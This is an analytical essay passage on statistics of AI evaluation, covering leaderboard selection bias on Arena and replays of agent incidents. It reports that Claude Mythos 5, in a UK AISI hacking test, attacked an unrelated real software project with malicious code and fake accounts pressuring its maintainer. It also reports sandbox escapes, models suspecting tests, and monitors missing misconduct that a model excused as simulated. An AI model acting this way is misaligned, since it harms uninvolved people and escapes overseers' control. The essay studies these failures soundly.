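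*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from universities. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer with 27 variants made one of them public, and that it ranked second on the leaderboard.

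Testing many variants raises the published score even if they are all equally good. Suppose ten identical variants each get a score equal to their true rating plus normally distributed random noise. The chance that one variant's error is below x standard deviations is Φ(x), so the chance that all ten are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰. This equals one half at x = 1.50, where Φ(x) is 0.933, so the best of the ten scores has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard deviations too high. The average excess is slightly larger, at 1.54 standard deviations, because the best score is occasionally far too high. If voters rated the winner again from scratch, its score would fall by that amount on average.

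Singh and colleagues put the noise in an Arena rating at about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. The best of ten equal variants would then come out about 10 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14. (The paper gives 18 for 50 variants, using an approximation that runs high for numbers this small.)

They also tried it on the site itself. Two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the company where several of them work, scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

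### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputes both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It correctly points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. With margins like these, chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer who always publishes the higher of two such scores still gains on average.

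The operators had a stronger objection to a simulation in the paper. Singh and colleagues report its gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed, and that its own analysis gave a boost of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points for identical variants. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators explain that the simulation confused luck with the choice of a better model, and argue that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

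The formula for regression to the mean can separate real differences between variants from noise. Singh and colleagues use an example in which the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the reliability of a score is 20² / (20² + 6.3²), or 0.91, so 91% of the winner's lead over the average variant is real.

| Variants tested | Spread of true ratings | Winner's average real lead | Average luck in its score |
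|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 20 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 50 | 0 points | 0 points | 14 points |
| 50 | 20 points | 43 points | 4 points |

The operators are therefore right that most of a large gain would be real. It would still be unfair to a developer who submitted only one variant without knowing that more were allowed. Singh and colleagues believe only some companies knew, while LMArena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

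LMArena also argued that luck disappears as new votes arrive, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had received 2,000 votes after its release. The new votes help more if the old ones are dropped. If 2,000 new votes are added to 3,000 from the private test, about 60% of the luck remains in the average, but a score based only on the new votes contains none of it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 2026, still lets developers test several variants privately, and labels the released model's score preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

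Outsiders usually don't know how many variants of a model a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and the best score owes less to luck. In the examples they work through, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also checked 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tried no hidden variants. One of the other three leads would no longer be significant if the developer had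 tried three or more.

Even a real lead on Arena may not extend to other tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on Arena itself. Still, it shows that a model can improve greatly on one measure without improving on another. A developer who chooses among variants by one test will tend to release a model that is better on that test than on others, which adds to the model's jaggedness even when every published score is accurate.

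## Serious incidents, published and then replayed on later models

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands, browsing the web and using online accounts. Their worst failures are harmful actions, which the public usually hears about one at a time. In 2026, researchers began to replay such incidents by putting the same model, and later ones, in the situation where things went wrong. A replay is a kind of retest, so the choice of situation affects its results too.

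### One run out of 43

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could break into simulated computer networks. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code, made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. In its written reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

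The conditions were unusually permissive. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. The test also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into Claude Fable 5, the version for general release.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, 43 of them by Mythos 5. Models took unsanctioned actions in ten runs, nine of them by Mythos 5. Those nine are 21% of Mythos 5's runs, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. The attack on the software project, by far the most serious case, happened in a single run, or about 2% of Mythos 5's runs.

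### The same moment, replayed

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run for AISI. On long tasks, software regularly condenses a model's work so far into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers made such a summary of the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced wording that called real people simulated, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model generated realistic replies to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

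They also added to the summary up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They ran 25 replays of each model at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 per model. A replay counted as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the true rate at that point is probably above 89%. The clarifications did not change how often it attacked, but with about four of them in place, it usually said when asked directly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had likewise failed the car wash question despite having the relevant fact. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly reduced the attacks, though Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

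A rate near 100% in the replays is compatible with one attack in 43 original runs. The chance of an attack in a whole run is the chance of reaching the point where the replays start multiplied by the chance of continuing from there, and the replays measure only the second. Mythos 5 rarely reached that point, but nearly always continued once it did. Quoting the replay rate as the rate for the whole test would overstate it by a factor of about 40, and the test was far from ordinary use.

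Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In one, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. When Anthropic reran it from points in that transcript, the model usually kept attacking, so the original run had made it look more careful than it was.

Järviniemi and colleagues gave the same summary to nine other models, and 42% of the replays across all ten counted as continued attacks. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, never attacked in 225 replays. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently did. But every model started from Mythos 5's notes, which included a ranked list of next steps that mostly continued the attack. The replays therefore measure whether a model abandons an attack already under way, and a model that continues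 the attack might never have started one on its own.

### A hundred new scenarios

To test whether the behaviour was limited to one transcript, Järviniemi and colleagues used software to generate 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Each stated a target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't.

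| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
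| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Mythos 5's 60% comes from new runs in new scenarios, so bad luck in the original run can't have inflated it. But the researchers chose this type of scenario because Mythos 5 had gone wrong in a similar one. As with Yang and Wang's new engineering problems, the 60% is therefore a fair estimate for this family of challenges but not for hacking tests in general.

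When researchers build a test around one model's failure, both earlier and later models should tend to do better on it, just as regression in Galton's height data ran in both directions. Among the Claude models, the failure rate is highest for Mythos 5 and lower for earlier and later models. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low because that model ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

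The rate for OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from 0% to 7% to 32%. Selection can't explain this rise, since nobody built the scenarios around GPT-6 Astra. But Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the claim that the results of its commands were fabricated, and a model might act with less restraint in an environment it treats as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

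GPT-5.5's zero does not show restraint either. When the model stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone further. This is a floor effect, in which lack of skill hides a willingness to attack. Greater ability usually removes wrong answers from a failure list, but here it can add failures.

In September, Anthropic recreated a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the two later models had tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. Both tests show a large improvement since Mythos 5, but how much of the problem appears to remain depends heavily on the scenario.

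### Why the later Claude models did better

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, less often in controlled tests. Help Net Security reported that month that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 had used files or credentials from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

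It isn't clear whether Anthropic chose these scenarios because Mythos 5 had failed them. One reason to suspect so is that the tests Anthropic built after the earlier incidents included tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking the sandbox. The 39% can't come from the runs that led to the choice, because runs selected for failure would all be failures. Run noise is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, and if selection caused it, the most likely way is through model idiosyncrasy.

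Chen's figures for exam questions give a rough limit on that effect. The errors of two similarly accurate models were about half as strongly correlated as those of two runs of one model. If misconduct followed the same pattern, which nobody has checked, a different model with the same overall tendency to misbehave would have broken out in about 20% of scenarios. Selection could then explain half of the relative fall, but not a drop to 3%.

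Targeted training is a more plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in September that it was fixing or removing training tasks that rewarded misconduct and expanding its training in good behaviour. It had also added tests modelled on the incidents to its pre-release checks. If it trained models on close copies of those tests, scores could improve without much change in how the models behave elsewhere.

There is some evidence of a broader improvement. Anthropic suspected that biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, had contributed to the incidents. It measured this bias on a new set of questions kept out of training, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates among its production models. More alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, also lowered the rate on these questions. But Anthropic did not find a single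 root cause for the bias, and a better score on these questions doesn't guarantee better behaviour in a long hacking task.

The other serious possible explanation is that the newer models more often suspect they are being tested. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test, one that checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models raised it much more often. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing over whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

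Awareness of being tested would have to prevent about 92% of the misconduct to lower the sandbox rate from 39% to 3.1% on its own. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's behavioural audit, in which software examined the models' internal activity as well as their words. Such awareness was judged to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If awareness had prevented misconduct in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and nothing else had changed, the rate would have fallen only to about 22%.

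But awareness varies from test to test. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If suspicion was that common in the sandbox tests and always led to good behaviour, it could explain the whole fall. But it probably didn't always lead to good behaviour, since a model can raise the possibility of a test and then act as it would have anyway. Mythos 5.2 also did no better than Opus 5.5 in the sandbox, despite its higher awareness score in the audit. However, both rates are so low that a difference would be hard to see.

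Training therefore probably accounts for a good part of the improvement, but the share is unknown. cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often its models suspect a test but gives little or no estimate of how much that suspicion changes their behaviour. Such an estimate would be more useful here than another low score. Suspecting that a test is a simulation can also raise a model's measured rate of misconduct, as it may have done for GPT-6 Astra, so the error could go in either direction.

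### Incidents without a count of runs

The reference list in Järviniemi and colleagues' report includes three notices and nine misalignment reports that OpenAI had published by September 2026, and *Fortune* put the total at 19 cases by 16 October. These counts can't be turned into rates without the number of runs. Nineteen cases would mean a serious problem on about one run in 500 if there were 10,000 runs, but on about one in five million if there were 100 million. The 2020 magazine article about GPT-3 also gave no way to work out a rate, because it printed the failures without the matching successes. OpenAI's total may have grown because the company searched harder or published more of what it found, so the growth doesn't show that its agents were getting worse.

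A count of runs is useful only if it covers the right runs. Anthropic searched several sets of transcripts for cases in which its models had attacked real systems, and the apparent rate depends heavily on which set is used to calculate it.

| Transcripts counted | Number | Runs with a serious incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the widest search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
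| Those with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Hacking tests that might have had internet access | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 24,000 |

A model can't attack a real company without an internet connection, so the last row is the best evidence of its inclinations. Even those 141,000 runs probably include many in which the model never encountered a real target.

Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, some kinds of unwanted action by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If each completion is a single reply and replies are independent, a rate of exactly 0.01% would give a 200-reply task about a 2% chance of at least one such action. These actions were also milder than an attack on a stranger's software, so the reported rate isn't directly comparable to AISI's 60%.

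### Old failures cited as current, and failures nobody reports

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman argued that researchers who want to counter hype about AI often cite failures of outdated models as though they applied to the best current ones. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment in which adding a distracting sentence fooled the reading models of the time. Later papers kept citing it after much better models had replaced those. Bowman warned that such claims leave people less prepared for the effects of future advances and damage researchers' credibility, which makes it harder to deal with harms that AI already causes.

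The 2026 incidents can be misused in the same way. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June, so by mid-October some readers were reading about models that had since been replaced. Anyone who now cites Mythos 5's 60% as Claude's behaviour is ignoring at least three later models that scored 1% or less on the same scenarios. Outdated results can also make current models look safer than they are. Someone who judged OpenAI's models by GPT-5.5's zero would have been badly wrong about GPT-6 Astra. The remedy in both cases is to give the model's name and the date, and to retest before generalising.

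Conversely, the public may learn of only a small share of failures. A developer has a reason to keep quiet about misconduct, just as it has a reason to publish only its best leaderboard score, and it may also fail to notice it. Anthropic's first search, which covered the 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found them while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The attack on the software project became known because AISI, an outside tester, examined its own runs.

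How developers look for misconduct may also affect which kinds they find. When Anthropic tried its newer monitoring software on the earlier incidents, the monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Misconduct that comes with a convincing excuse is therefore less likely to reach any list of failures. If a company then trains its next model against the listed cases, the kinds of misconduct on the list could become rarer while misconduct with a convincing excuse continues. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these cases reliably.
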